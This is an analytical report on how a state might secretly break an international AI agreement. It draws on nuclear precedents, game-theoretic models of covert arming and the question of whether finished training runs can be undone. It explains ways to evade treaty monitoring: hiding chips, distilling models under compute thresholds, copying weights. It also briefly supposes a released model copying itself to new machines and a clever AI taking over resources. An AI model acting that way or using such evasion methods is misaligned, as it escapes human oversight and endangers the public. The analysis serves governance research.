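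The Soviet violation employed tens of thousands of people, yet it stayed deniable for about 15 years, and its exposure brought very little punishment. It would be wrong to expect the same under an AI agreement with serious monitoring, because the convention had no inspections and the Soviet Union was an unusually closed society. But the case is evidence against the common assumption that a project this big must leak quickly.

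Secrecy let the Soviet Union keep working on weapons that the United States had renounced in 1969, without giving the Americans a reason to start again. Unlike Syria, it didn't need secrecy to protect its laboratories from attack. Many of the Soviet scientists and officials involved believed that the Americans were secretly continuing too. A state might hide its training of a prohibited model for much the same reason, since an open violation would release its rivals from their own limits.

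It is less clear what the Soviet Union gained from its secret weapons. It never used them in a war, and a weapon can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. A secret AI model could be more useful, because its owner could use it for research or cyberattacks without revealing that it existed.

### Striking before completion

Opponents attacked Iran's nuclear programme before it had produced a weapon. Iran, an NPT member, denies wanting a bomb, but it secretly built enrichment plants that were exposed in 2002 and 2009. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. Narang regards it as a rare case of diplomacy moving a state from hiding (pursuing a bomb in secret) back to hedging (keeping the option to build one). The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits.

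In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The strikes were much less decisive against the uranium those plants had already enriched. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) puts the stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. That estimate is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started, and the IAEA can no longer establish the stock's size or location.

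By late November 2026 Iran still hadn't let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Murphy reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. There was also a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that it doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Meanwhile, Iran has raised the prospect of enriching to 90%, roughly weapons grade, as Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*

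The strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium far more than a demand to stop would have. They also ended the inspections through which the rest of the world had learned what Iran had. The enriched uranium may be buried under rubble or in a tunnel, and Iran has already done most of the work of turning it into bomb material.

An attack on a data centre halfway through a prohibited training run could similarly destroy the machines but miss the latest saved copy of the weights, if it was stored elsewhere. This slightly weakens the case for rushing to finish, because Iran's case suggests that opponents can't undo all the work even if they attack before it is finished.

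### Which of these would an AI violator resemble?

The United States and China are the states most able to break an AI agreement in a way that matters, and neither is much like Syria. Both have many chips, industries that can make or design more, and nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In Narang's terms they are natural sprinters, so the hiders' success rate of one in ten probably understates their chances.

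The sprinters' record of six successes in six attempts would overstate the chances of a government sprinting to finish prohibited AI training, though. Plan A would put each side's new data centres within reach of the other's weapons, and the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored facilities, so neither government would be as free from interference as sprinters usually are. A great power that wanted to cheat might do best by hiding for as long as the secret lasted and then sprinting with whatever it had. The Soviet programme is the nearest precedent for the hiding, but there is no good precedent for the sprint that would follow.

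A state that obeyed an AI agreement but kept its chips and best researchers together would closely resemble a nuclear hedger. The MIRI draft leaves most existing chips in place, so the major parties could all hedge legally. Most of Narang's hedgers never built a bomb, but a state with the chips already installed would have much less left to build than Japan or Sweden did.

The physical evidence also differs between nuclear weapons and AI. Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, which large plants take a long time to produce. When South Africa gave up its weapons, inspectors could compare the enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium the government declared, and Libya's equipment could be flown out of the country. A violator caught with a finished AI model could hand over the weights and keep a copy, which is impossible with uranium, so the nuclear cases probably make completed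 violations look easier to reverse than they would be in AI.

The sample is also small and may be incomplete. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, even if those ten cases are all there were. Some governments may have dropped a secret programme early and never told anyone. Counting them would lower the apparent success rate further, while counting any undetected successes would raise it.

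The nuclear record probably omits few successful secret programs, because a state with a secret bomb usually has a reason to let its enemies know eventually. Even so, the world learned the truth about South Africa's nuclear weapons because President de Klerk chose to disclose it. The owner of a secret AI model would have less reason to disclose it, since the model could be useful for years without anyone else knowing it existed.

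## Can a finished training run be undone?

Finishing a training run makes a violator somewhat safer, because it can hand over the model and still keep a copy. Opponents probably can't make sure that every copy is gone. But a model is of little use without chips to run it on, and opponents can find and destroy chips, so they might still take away most of the benefit.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments less able to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Losing track of existing chips is rated "difficult", while training a "catastrophically dangerous" model, a category that includes models able to help build a dangerous one, is rated "almost impossible". This gap supports the idea that completion is a threshold. But Barnett, who works at MIRI, is asking whether governments could ever again be confident that nobody was using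 such a model. A state planning a fait accompli cares about whether it would keep the benefits, which is easier to achieve.

A violation would pass through roughly seven stages:

| Stage | What opponents could still do | What they probably couldn't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted | Seize or destroy the chips | Very little |
| Run under way | Cut the power or destroy the chips | Saved versions of the weights, lessons learned so far |
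| Weights produced | Destroy the chips, demand the files | The knowledge of how to repeat the run |
| Weights copied | Watch or destroy any chips that could run the model | The copies |
| Model deployed | Destroy or disconnect the chips running it | Work the model has already done |
| Model builds its successor | The same, if they act in time | New training methods, the successor's weights |
| Advantage becomes power | Attack factories and forces, restart their own AI development | Possibly everything |

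### Before the run ends

Diverted chips are the easiest part to undo, because a violator who loses them has taken the risk without getting a model. Barnett thinks governments with enough political support could deal even with many chips in hidden facilities, but might never be able to reach chips spread among countless owners.

Stopping a run in progress is simple in principle, but one strike might not be enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that progress in distributed training, which splits a run between sites, will let many data centres act as one. A violator with spare chips elsewhere could also resume from the last saved weights.

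A developer can also continue training a model after a run has finished. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced a stronger version, K3.1 Pro, in October. 问舟 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Moonshot made the new version by training K3 further on tasks from hundreds of fields. K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% on Agent Arena, up from 0.9% for K3. This ranking uses real sessions to estimate how much a model improves on the average one. If inspectors had stopped the further training halfway through, Moonshot would still have had K3.

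A covert project that worked the same way would make its gains gradually. It would have less reason to risk everything on a single finishing date, and by the time opponents interrupted a training run, the violator might already have most of what it wanted.

### Copying and deletion

K3.1 Pro also shows how large the files are. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At the common precision of two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes (TB), according to 问舟. Rounding each weight to four bits reduces the total to about 1.4 TB. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the K3 download at 1.56 TB. Either compressed model would fit on a portable drive costing a few hundred dollars, and a ten-gigabit connection could send it abroad in around 20 minutes.

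AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying such files is trivial for anyone with unthrottled access to them. A company can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves the building, but this doesn't help against a government that owns the building.

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves numerous versions along the way, so destroying one copy is not enough. Tamper-proof logs of the whole process would help, but a developer might get around them with a side-channel attack, which recovers secret data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Such attacks are much easier for someone with free access to the machines than for an outsider. And if monitoring starts only when the violation is discovered, the developer may have moved a copy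 elsewhere months earlier.

Even if a violator gave in and deleted everything, its rivals would have no way to know and would have to keep treating it as the owner of the model. It would get little credit for complying, so it would have little reason to comply. A demand to delete the weights therefore seems even weaker than the demands to return territory, where everyone could at least see whether the troops had left.

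Opponents could instead try to stop the violator from running the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely, but this only works if the security is in place before anyone copies the weights out. Otherwise, as Barnett notes, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, either to detect forbidden uses or to check that the chips run only approved models.

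The MIRI draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100e. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, slightly too little to hold the compressed K3.1 Pro. Sixteen H200s, which calculate at the same speed but have more memory, would hold it easily. A cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters, which Barnett mentions as a defence against distributed training, would probably be useful here too.

### What survives without the file

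Even if opponents somehow destroyed every copy, the people who trained the model would remember which data and methods worked and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive ideas had failed. Governments can blow up a data centre if a deal fails, but "you can't really uninvent algorithms," as Daniel Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026. He gives this as a reason why Plan A restricts algorithms more tightly than chips.

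The knowledge gained from a first attempt could save a lot of time on a second. According to Barnett, better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 20,000 H100s for a little over three years. If the first attempt taught the violator how to get the same result with a third of the computation, the repeat would still need chips, but the same number could finish it in just over one year.

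A model's abilities can also survive in its outputs. In a technique called distillation, a developer collects a strong model's outputs and trains another model to imitate them. Kokotajlo names distillation as one way Chinese AI models learn from American ones. The imitating model is usually weaker than the original, but the collected outputs are only text, so someone searching for forbidden weights would not recognise their importance.

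Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, can take little enough compute to stay under a treaty limit. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A run just below 10^22 FLOP, where the MIRI draft starts to require approval, could therefore train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens of the stronger model's output. Sixteen H100s could do this in about two weeks. It is uncertain how much of the stronger model's ability would transfer, and a model that small would probably lose much of it. But a violator that expected to lose its best model might still distill it as a precaution.

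### Publishing the weights

A violator could go further and publish the weights online. Moonshot openly releases the weights of its models, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone can now run the latest model independently.

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are released, even if they went to a single known partner. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper about testing whether AI models leak personal data, explains that a company offering a model as an online service can still respond to new attacks by tightening its controls, retraining the model or withdrawing it. Barnett sees slightly more hope for released weights if only a few people have them, because the authorities might be able to stop further spread, though they could never be sure they had succeeded. After thousands of downloads, the other parties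 would have to worry about every suitable computing cluster in the world.

Publication would also destroy the violator's lead, because its rivals could download the model too. A government that wanted an advantage would therefore keep the weights to itself. It might still threaten to publish them if anyone attacked its data centres, which would most frighten governments that thought the model was dangerous no matter who controlled it.

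Barnett describes a worse case in which the released model can obtain computing power and copy itself to new machines without human help. Researchers have considered countermeasures as extreme as shutting down the internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude. Even those might fail, since some data centres are shielded.

### What the owner still needs

A copy of a model on a hard drive does nothing until someone runs it, and 问舟 stresses that being able to download K3.1 Pro is very different from being able to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for the earlier K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. That is still far fewer than the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Barnett gives for training a frontier model.

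A government left with only 64 chips after an attack would still have its trained model, but it could run only one modest service, not a national research programme or a large cyber campaign. A covert project with 100,000 chips could run about 1,500 groups of that size, each answering many requests at once, which might amount to a very large workforce. The owner would normally run the model on the same chips that trained it, so destroying them remains worthwhile after the training run has ended.

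The violator could then try to rebuild. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes a state that copies out its weights and research just before its data centres are destroyed, and then starts the race to rebuild with a decisive lead. To prevent this, Davidson argues, opponents would also have to destroy the chip factories and any robots that could quickly build new ones. Under Plan A, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy, and a government might well decide against it. So the violator's hardware can be eliminated, but the more industry it could use to replace that hardware, the more its opponents would have to destroy.

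Opponents have two other ways to remove the violator's advantage without removing its model. They could steal the model's weights, which encode its core capabilities, according to RAND researchers who studied how to protect weights. Or they could restart their own training, probably with far more chips than the covert project had. Either would leave the violator without much of a lead. Restarting would also end the agreement, so it would be a poor remedy for anyone who signed because they thought stronger AI was too dangerous to build.

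### Would a stronger model be decisive?

A state with the best model would also have to turn it into power over other states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge for an American national project. Even very fast research takes time to affect military power. In an example from OpenAI, AI makes progress in undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030, and by 2040 navies have equipment they would not have expected until much later. That would be an enormous change, but ten years would give a rival plenty of time to notice and respond.

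In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader wanted the world to dismantle its chip industry instead. A Plan A author replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a lot under a shutdown. By 2040, the author said, the project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while everyone else made no progress. It might then be a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence could follow a few years later. The author added that it wasn't obvious either way.

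The reader was less worried about a secretly built model, even one smarter than anything else in the world. If the model could build invincible "nanobot-armies in a basement", its owner would win. Otherwise the owner would have to build robots, use them to build better robots, and eventually mass-produce chips and drones. In a world with little computing power or robotics, other governments would probably notice the build-up and bomb it. Under Plan A, by contrast, the robots, drones and enormous data centres would already exist, and a clever AI might find a way to move a few percent of the chips out of easy bombing range and take over the rest of what it needed.

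The two arguments are partly about different stages. The original argument is about whether the secret model would be better than everyone else's, and under Plan A it probably wouldn't be. The reader's argument is about what the owner of a better model could do with it, and there Plan A does look more vulnerable. Neither argument covers a model good enough at hacking to disable a rival's weapons or data centres, which could be decisive without factories or any other visible construction.

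Another commenter, who had spent years in industrial environments, thought the scenario underestimated how long physical work takes. The commenter said that even folding sheet metal is very hard for machine learning, and that self-building factories would take years to get going even in the most aggressive case. Kokotajlo's team expects capable robots to arrive soon after AI can do AI research. If the commenter is right, opponents would have years between discovering a finished model and facing an army built with its help.

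Davidson fears they might have only days. This fear depends on an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make the explosion about five times faster. At that rate, Plan A's roughly ten-thousandfold increase in compute by 2040 would make it about 600 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year could finish in a day. But this scenario involves a state misusing its huge declared data centres, and a small hidden cluster couldn't necessarily do the same.

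Kokotajlo argues in the interview that anyone who thinks a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should also think that the open projects, with far more chips, could get there in a few months. Fast progress would make a secret model more valuable, but it would also let the other parties overtake it sooner. However, they might find out too late or be unwilling to start.

Much depends on whether the finished model can speed up AI research. If it can't, the violator can keep a useful model for good, but opponents can still take away most of its value by destroying chips, at the risk of a war. If it can, every week of delay gives the violator better methods and perhaps a stronger model, which are as hard to delete as the first one. Barnett notes that such a model could make rapid progress just by running, without another large training run for inspectors to catch. In the discussion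 of *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors likewise says that covert projects become much more worrying if the agreement starts deep into an intelligence explosion.

The threshold that matters may therefore come some time after a run ends, when the model starts to produce useful research, or it may never come. It could also come before the run ends, if an intermediate version is already good enough to do this. Barnett writes that nobody knows how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous progress by itself.

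## When would a secret rush pay?

Finishing a training run makes its gains harder to take away, but that gives a state a reason to cheat only if it has a decent chance of finishing before anyone stops it. Game theorists have studied a closely related problem, in which a state can build up its military power in secret and a rival might attack to prevent it.

Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war because of a commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its new strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise later. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, even though both would do better with a deal.

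*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power result from governments' decisions to invest in their militaries, not from economic growth. A rival that notices the investment can threaten to attack before it takes effect, and the threat may be enough to stop the government from investing at all. A shift caused by a prohibited training run would also be deliberate.

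### Arming under the threat of attack

Debs and Monteiro's simplest model has two states and two periods. In the first period, one state decides whether to arm at a cost *k*. If it arms, its rival gets proof of this with probability *d*. If it doesn't arm, the rival sees nothing. The rival then either attacks, which destroys any new capability before it is ready, or offers a peaceful settlement of their dispute. If the rival doesn't attack, a state that armed will be stronger in the second period and can get a better settlement.

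Let *E* be the extra benefit that arming brings in the second period, and *C* the cost of a preventive war. If *E* is smaller than *k*, arming isn't worth the money, so there is no war. If *E* is smaller than *C*, the rival would rather live with an armed neighbour than fight, so the state can arm without being attacked.

Secrecy matters when *E* is larger than both. The rival would then attack if it had proof, and a state that gets caught has wasted its investment. It stays unarmed if

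(1 − *d*) × *E* ≤ *k*,

that is, if the benefit of arming, multiplied by the chance of getting away with it, doesn't cover the cost. With perfect visibility the left side is zero, so the state doesn't arm and the rival has no reason to attack. The threat works without anyone carrying it out.

Suppose *E* is 10, *k* is 1 and *C* is 5. Detection then has to be at least 90% likely to deter the state. Below that level, neither side has a fixed plan that works. If the state always armed, the rival would always attack, and arming would be pointless. If the state never armed, the rival would never attack, and arming would pay. In the model, each side therefore acts unpredictably. These are the results for a few invented cases:

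| Chance of detecting arming | Cost of war | How often the state arms | How often the rival attacks after seeing nothing | Share of wars against a state that isn't arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 67% | 80% | 31% |
| 80% | 5 | 83% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 80% | 64% |
| 90% or more | 5 | Never | Never | No wars |

The rival attacks on suspicion because it knows that a state that had armed undetected would look the same as one that hadn't armed. In the top row, even when the rival sees no sign of arming, there is still an even chance that the state is arming. Since a war would mean a loss of 5 but could prevent a loss of 10, attacking leaves the rival no worse off on average.

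Improving detection from 50% to 80% makes the state arm more often, because the rival finds a clean result more reassuring and attacks less often after seeing one. The overall chance of war falls only slightly, from 87% to 83%. Arming and war both disappear once detection reaches 90%. The sharp threshold is partly an artefact of the mathematics, since real governments don't choose between war and peace at random. But the example suggests that a monitoring system could improve a lot before it deterred anyone.

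In the third row of the table, the rival loses less by attacking. The state arms less often, but the rival attacks on suspicion just as often, so most of its attacks hit a state that isn't arming. Debs and Monteiro find the same pattern in a longer version of the game when a preventive war sets its target back for more periods. In AI, such an attack might be a cyberattack on a data centre. Governments that could sabotage each other's computers at little risk might mostly hit computers that were being used legally.

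A rival could pay the state not to arm, but the payments would make war more attractive to the rival, because a successful attack would prevent arming without any payment. A patient state demands larger payments because it cares more about the long-run benefits of arming. The same difficulty could affect an AI agreement that tried to buy compliance by sharing the benefits of permitted AI, especially if the payments had to continue for decades.

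The model has only one state that might cheat, whereas the United States and China would each have to worry about the other. The model also suggests that secrecy might matter less between them than for a weaker state. War between nuclear powers would be so destructive that each might tolerate almost any violation by the other, in which case a violator wouldn't need to hide to avoid an attack. It would still have reason to hide if it wanted its rival to keep obeying the limits.

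### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, left in 1998 and didn't return until November 2002. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and a later American search found neither an active nuclear programme nor stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

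This case closely matches the dangerous conditions in the model. American leaders expected to lose fairly little in a war, thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be a grave threat, and didn't trust a clean inspection to rule one out. Iraq had successfully deceived inspectors before, which deepened their distrust.

The Iraq case is weaker evidence that better information would have prevented the war. Inspectors were gathering useful information when the United States decided not to wait for more. Some American officials also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons, and might have favoured an invasion whatever the inspectors found. In the model, a rival that got reliable enough information would stop attacking, but a government that had already made up its mind might find reasons to distrust it.

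*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) studies a similar situation in which the worried nation can demand that the other open its facilities, instead of attacking on imperfect intelligence. This option would help an innocent state under an AI agreement, but only partly, because a government that opens a data centre can show what the chips there are doing but can't prove that it has no other data centres. Iraq had much the same problem in 2003, when it couldn't prove that it had no hidden weapons of mass destruction.

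### Surprise and shifting power

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state hides its plans because its rival would attack if it knew. Ahmer Tarar (2016) modeled military land grabs to examine why a state might seize territory instead of negotiating for it. Hastey (2020), in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, credits Tarar with breaking new ground, because earlier models mostly let states choose between bargaining and war.

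Tarar explains faits accomplis in two ways. The first is that a state doesn't know how much its opponent will tolerate, so it takes what it guesses it can, and a wrong guess leads to war. The second is that surprise gives the state an advantage, which it would lose by opening negotiations, because they would give the owner warning and time to prepare. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes Tarar's fait accompli as the result of a commitment problem. For example, the owner could promise not to reinforce its defences during talks, but the other side would have little reason to believe it.

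The surprise explanation applies easily to AI. The uncertainty explanation applies too, though a violator also can't be sure what its own model will be able to do. A government that meant to go slightly past the limit might produce a model its rivals couldn't accept, or one too weak to have been worth the risk.

In Hastey's own model, power also shifts over time. A rising state and a declining state dispute a piece of territory. In each round, the declining state can attack or offer a share. The rising state can accept the offer, attack, or seize a larger share at some loss to itself. If it seizes land, the declining state decides whether to accept the loss or go to war.

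The option to seize land can raise the offer that the declining state has to make, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the territory is worth 100, the rise is complete, and each side has an even chance of winning a war but would lose 10 in value by fighting, whoever wins. Without the option, the rising state can expect 40 from war, so the declining state can satisfy it by offering 40. With the option, the rising state can seize as much as 60 without provoking a war, because the declining state would keep 40, which is all it could expect from fighting. If the rising state loses 5 in value by seizing land, it still gains 55, so the declining state has to offer 55 to prevent a seizure.

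The declining state therefore loses an extra 15 even though nobody seizes anything. Its opponent can now exploit the declining state's reluctance to fight, whereas before the declining state could exploit its opponent's. Letting the opponent grow is now more dangerous, so Hastey concludes that the declining state will start a preventive war under a wider range of conditions. By the same reasoning, the possibility of a secret training run could make an AI agreement less stable, even if nobody intended to attempt one.

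If power is shifting quickly, the rising state has more to gain by waiting, so it threatens to take less at first and more later. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, faster growth in its power reduces the amount it threatens to take for the first nine rounds and increases it after that. Hastey also finds that a state that could seize land easily may pretend otherwise, because revealing this could provoke an attack while it is still weak.

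A covert AI project that was improving quickly would have similar reasons to rush to finish a model and then keep it secret, rather than reveal it immediately as in the usual fait accompli.

Hastey admits to leaving out the possibility that gains add to a state's power, which would matter a great deal here. A state that expected its model to speed up AI research would have a stronger reason to act early than Hastey's rising state does. The historical test covers only two disputes, both with China as the rising state, so it can't show much about how other states would behave. Hastey traces China's seizures in the South China Sea, and its restraint towards Japan in the East China Sea, to differences in the cost of seizing territory and in how power was shifting.

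### A condition for cheating

None of these models quite fits a training run, which takes months, could be discovered on any day, and might bring a penalty even after it has finished. The following illustration uses invented numbers to combine these features in a single condition.

Suppose the other parties discover hidden runs at a constant rate of *h* per month. A run that lasts *T* months then finishes unseen with probability

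*p* = exp(−*hT*).

The state gains *G* from a finished model and suffers a penalty *S* after completion. If the others catch it earlier, it loses *L*. It pays *k* for the project either way. Cheating pays if

*p*(*G* − *S*) − (1 − *p*)*L* > *k*.

The penalty *S* applies to every finished run, so the condition assumes the others always find out eventually. If they might not, *S* is the average penalty, which is smaller.

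Let *G* be 10, *S* be 4, *L* be 3 and *k* be 1. The state then needs a better than 44% chance of finishing unseen. A 12-month run offers this if *h* is below about 0.068, which means that a hidden run would go undiscovered for about 15 months on average. Changing only the penalty after completion gives these results:

| Penalty after completion (*S*) | Chance of finishing unseen must exceed | A 12-month run pays if *h* is below | Average time to discovery at that rate |
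|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forgiven) | 31% | 0.098 | 10 months |
| 4 | 44% | 0.068 | 15 months |
| 8 | 80% | 0.019 | 54 months |

If *S* were 9 or more, the run wouldn't be worthwhile even if the state were certain to finish it. But such a penalty deters a government only if it believes the others will impose it, and they would decide after the damage was done. As *Salami Tactics* notes, they would also have to start any war themselves, so a violator might expect a much smaller penalty than the treaty threatened.

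If both penalties are zero, the condition is the same as Debs and Monteiro's. The state would lose only the cost of the project if the others caught it, so it would try if its chance of success were above 10%. Narang's hiders were in roughly this position if they expected that getting caught would end their programme but not their regime.

The example also shows the value of finishing. A completed run leaves the state with 6, before the cost of the project, while an interrupted one leaves it with −3. If the others could undo a finished run as easily as an unfinished one and would punish it in the same way, both outcomes would be −3, and secrecy could not make cheating worthwhile. Undoing only part of the gain could also be enough. If the others could destroy half of the model's value by attacking the chips that run it, and still impose the penalty of 4, the state would be left with 1. That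 only just covers its costs, so it would gain nothing even from a run that was certain to finish.

A state also has more reason to continue as the run nears its end. With *h* = 0.06 and the original penalties, a 12-month run is worth only 0.4 on average at the start, so the government might easily decide against it. After nine months without discovery, the government has already paid for the project and only three risky months remain, so continuing is worth about 4.5. If it could still abandon the run without punishment, it would give up far more by stopping than it would have by never starting, so a threat that could have prevented the run might not be enough to end it.

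Several of the assumptions are too simple. The rate of discovery wouldn't be constant, because inspections happen on particular dates and a defector might reveal everything at once. The other parties would also need time to stop the run after discovering it. If they need two months to agree on a response and carry it out, a 12-month run is vulnerable for only its first ten months, and it pays at any rate below about 0.081 instead of 0.068. The example also treats the other parties' behaviour as fixed. If they worked out that cheating paid, they would probably look harder, or attack on suspicion as Debs and Monteiro's rival does.

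### Speed against secrecy

The obvious way to finish before anyone notices is to use more chips. Doubling the chips roughly halves *T*, but a larger project is also easier to find. If doubling the chips also doubles *h*, then *hT* and the chance of finishing unseen stay the same. Rushing improves the state's chances only if *h* grows more slowly than training speed.

It might, because some of the risk has little to do with size. A small project could have the same leaky ministry behind it as a large one, and a spy with access to the head of government could expose either. Other risks do grow with the project, including those from purchases, electricity use, waste heat and the number of people who know. Suppose a 12-month run has a discovery rate of 0.08, half of it fixed and half proportional to the number of chips:

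| Chips | Length of run | Discovery rate per month | Chance of finishing unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 12 months | 0.08 | 38% |
| Twice as many | 6 months | 0.12 | 49% |
| Four times as many | 3 months | 0.20 | 55% |

With the original penalties, the state needs a 44% chance of finishing unseen, so the 12-month run isn't worth attempting but the six-month run is. Each further doubling of the chips helps less, because it can reduce only the fixed part of the risk. Even with unlimited chips, the chance of finishing unseen would never exceed 62%.

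Using more chips may also raise the cost. If doubling the chips raised *k* from 1 to 2, the state would need a 56% chance of finishing but would have only 49%, so the faster run wouldn't be worthwhile. The cost might not double, since the state could return the chips to legal use sooner. But hiding a second building or smuggling twice as many chips would cost money no matter how briefly the state used them.

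Going slowly could be better if large projects are disproportionately visible. This might happen if inspectors could easily see a site above a certain size but had almost no way of finding a smaller one. Suppose each doubling of the chips made discovery four times as likely per month. The six-month run would then have only a 15% chance of finishing unseen, while a run with half the original number of chips would take two years but have a 62% chance. The state might do better still by splitting the run between several small sites, although moving data between them would slow it down.

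A secret project could also be exposed in the months before training begins, while the state acquires the chips, installs them and supplies them with power. Using more chips shortens the training but probably lengthens the preparation. A government with a large declared stock might avoid much of this preparation by suddenly switching its monitored chips to a prohibited run. That would give it the fastest possible run but almost no secrecy, and its success would depend on how slowly other states responded.

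### Would a frightened government want the model?

The example assumes that the government wants the forbidden model. A government that signed an agreement because it thought advanced AI might kill everyone would have an obvious reason not to build it. Suppose it sees a 20% chance of losing control of the finished model, and a loss to itself of 30 if that happens. This reduces *G* from 10 to 4. With a penalty of 4 after completion, the model is no longer worth having even if nobody interrupts the run. If the penalty is forgiven, a 12-month run is worthwhile only when *h* is below about 0.047, which is less than half the previous limit.

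Even if two governments agreed about the danger, each could still prefer a private advantage. They would presumably set the limit at the point where going further would do more harm than good to the two of them together. But a government that went slightly further by itself would share the extra danger with its rival and keep the extra power for itself, so it could gain from a small violation that left the two of them worse off overall. If both became more worried, they would choose a lower limit, and each would still gain from slightly exceeding it.

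*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the commitment problem as particularly severe because the first country to develop superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage. It also argues that a lasting agreement needs a large penalty for breaking it, and expects other countries to impose most of that penalty through ostracism and worse trade and military cooperation. A state with a decisive advantage might not care about these penalties. In the example, raising *G* to 30 and cutting *S* to zero would make a 12-month run worthwhile even if the chance of finishing unseen were only 12%.

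The argument about private advantage is convincing for small violations, but it doesn't necessarily hold for large ones. The danger could rise steeply beyond the limit, until the violator's own share of it outweighed any advantage. A very small violation, meanwhile, might gain too little to justify the cost and the risk of punishment. If the governments were frightened enough, there might be no size of violation worth attempting.

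Whether a secret rush would be worthwhile depends largely on where the limit is. The MIRI draft's limits are so low that a government could accept that superintelligence would be catastrophic and still think it could go far past them without getting close to building it. Plan A would pause when AI is already at about the level of the best human experts, so any step further would be more obviously dangerous, but it might also bring a much larger advantage.

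A government that fears AI may still rush if it believes that a rival is secretly training a dangerous model, because obeying the agreement won't protect it from that model. Its own run would add to the danger, but perhaps not by much, and it might prefer that risk to depending on its rival's goodwill. Staff in the Soviet biological weapons programme often suspected that the Americans had a secret programme too, and the Soviet programme continued for 13 years after the Sverdlovsk leak had shown the danger to their own side.

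A leader who dismissed the warnings could order a secret training run over the objections of worried advisers. But the leader would need scientists and engineers to carry it out, and some of them might take the warnings seriously. Vladimir Pasechnik defected from a programme that threatened mainly other countries. A scientist who thought a secret model might kill everyone, including their own family, would have a stronger reason to expose it. Fear could therefore raise the chance of discovery even if it didn't change the leader's mind.

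## Could a secret run finish before it was discovered?

Whether a covert project could finish before it was discovered depends on how long it would need and how long the other parties would take to find it. The AI Futures Project has estimated the time needed in some detail, but there are very few estimates of the time to detection. The time needed also depends on the state's goal. A single prohibited run might take a few months, but reaching superintelligence on hidden chips would probably take many runs over several years, and the other parties would be looking the whole time.

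### How many chips could a state hide?

Plan A's team estimated that China would get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". They assumed that the Chinese government starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the American government carries out the plan equally well. A reader quotes the estimate in the comments on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post about research the scenario still needs.

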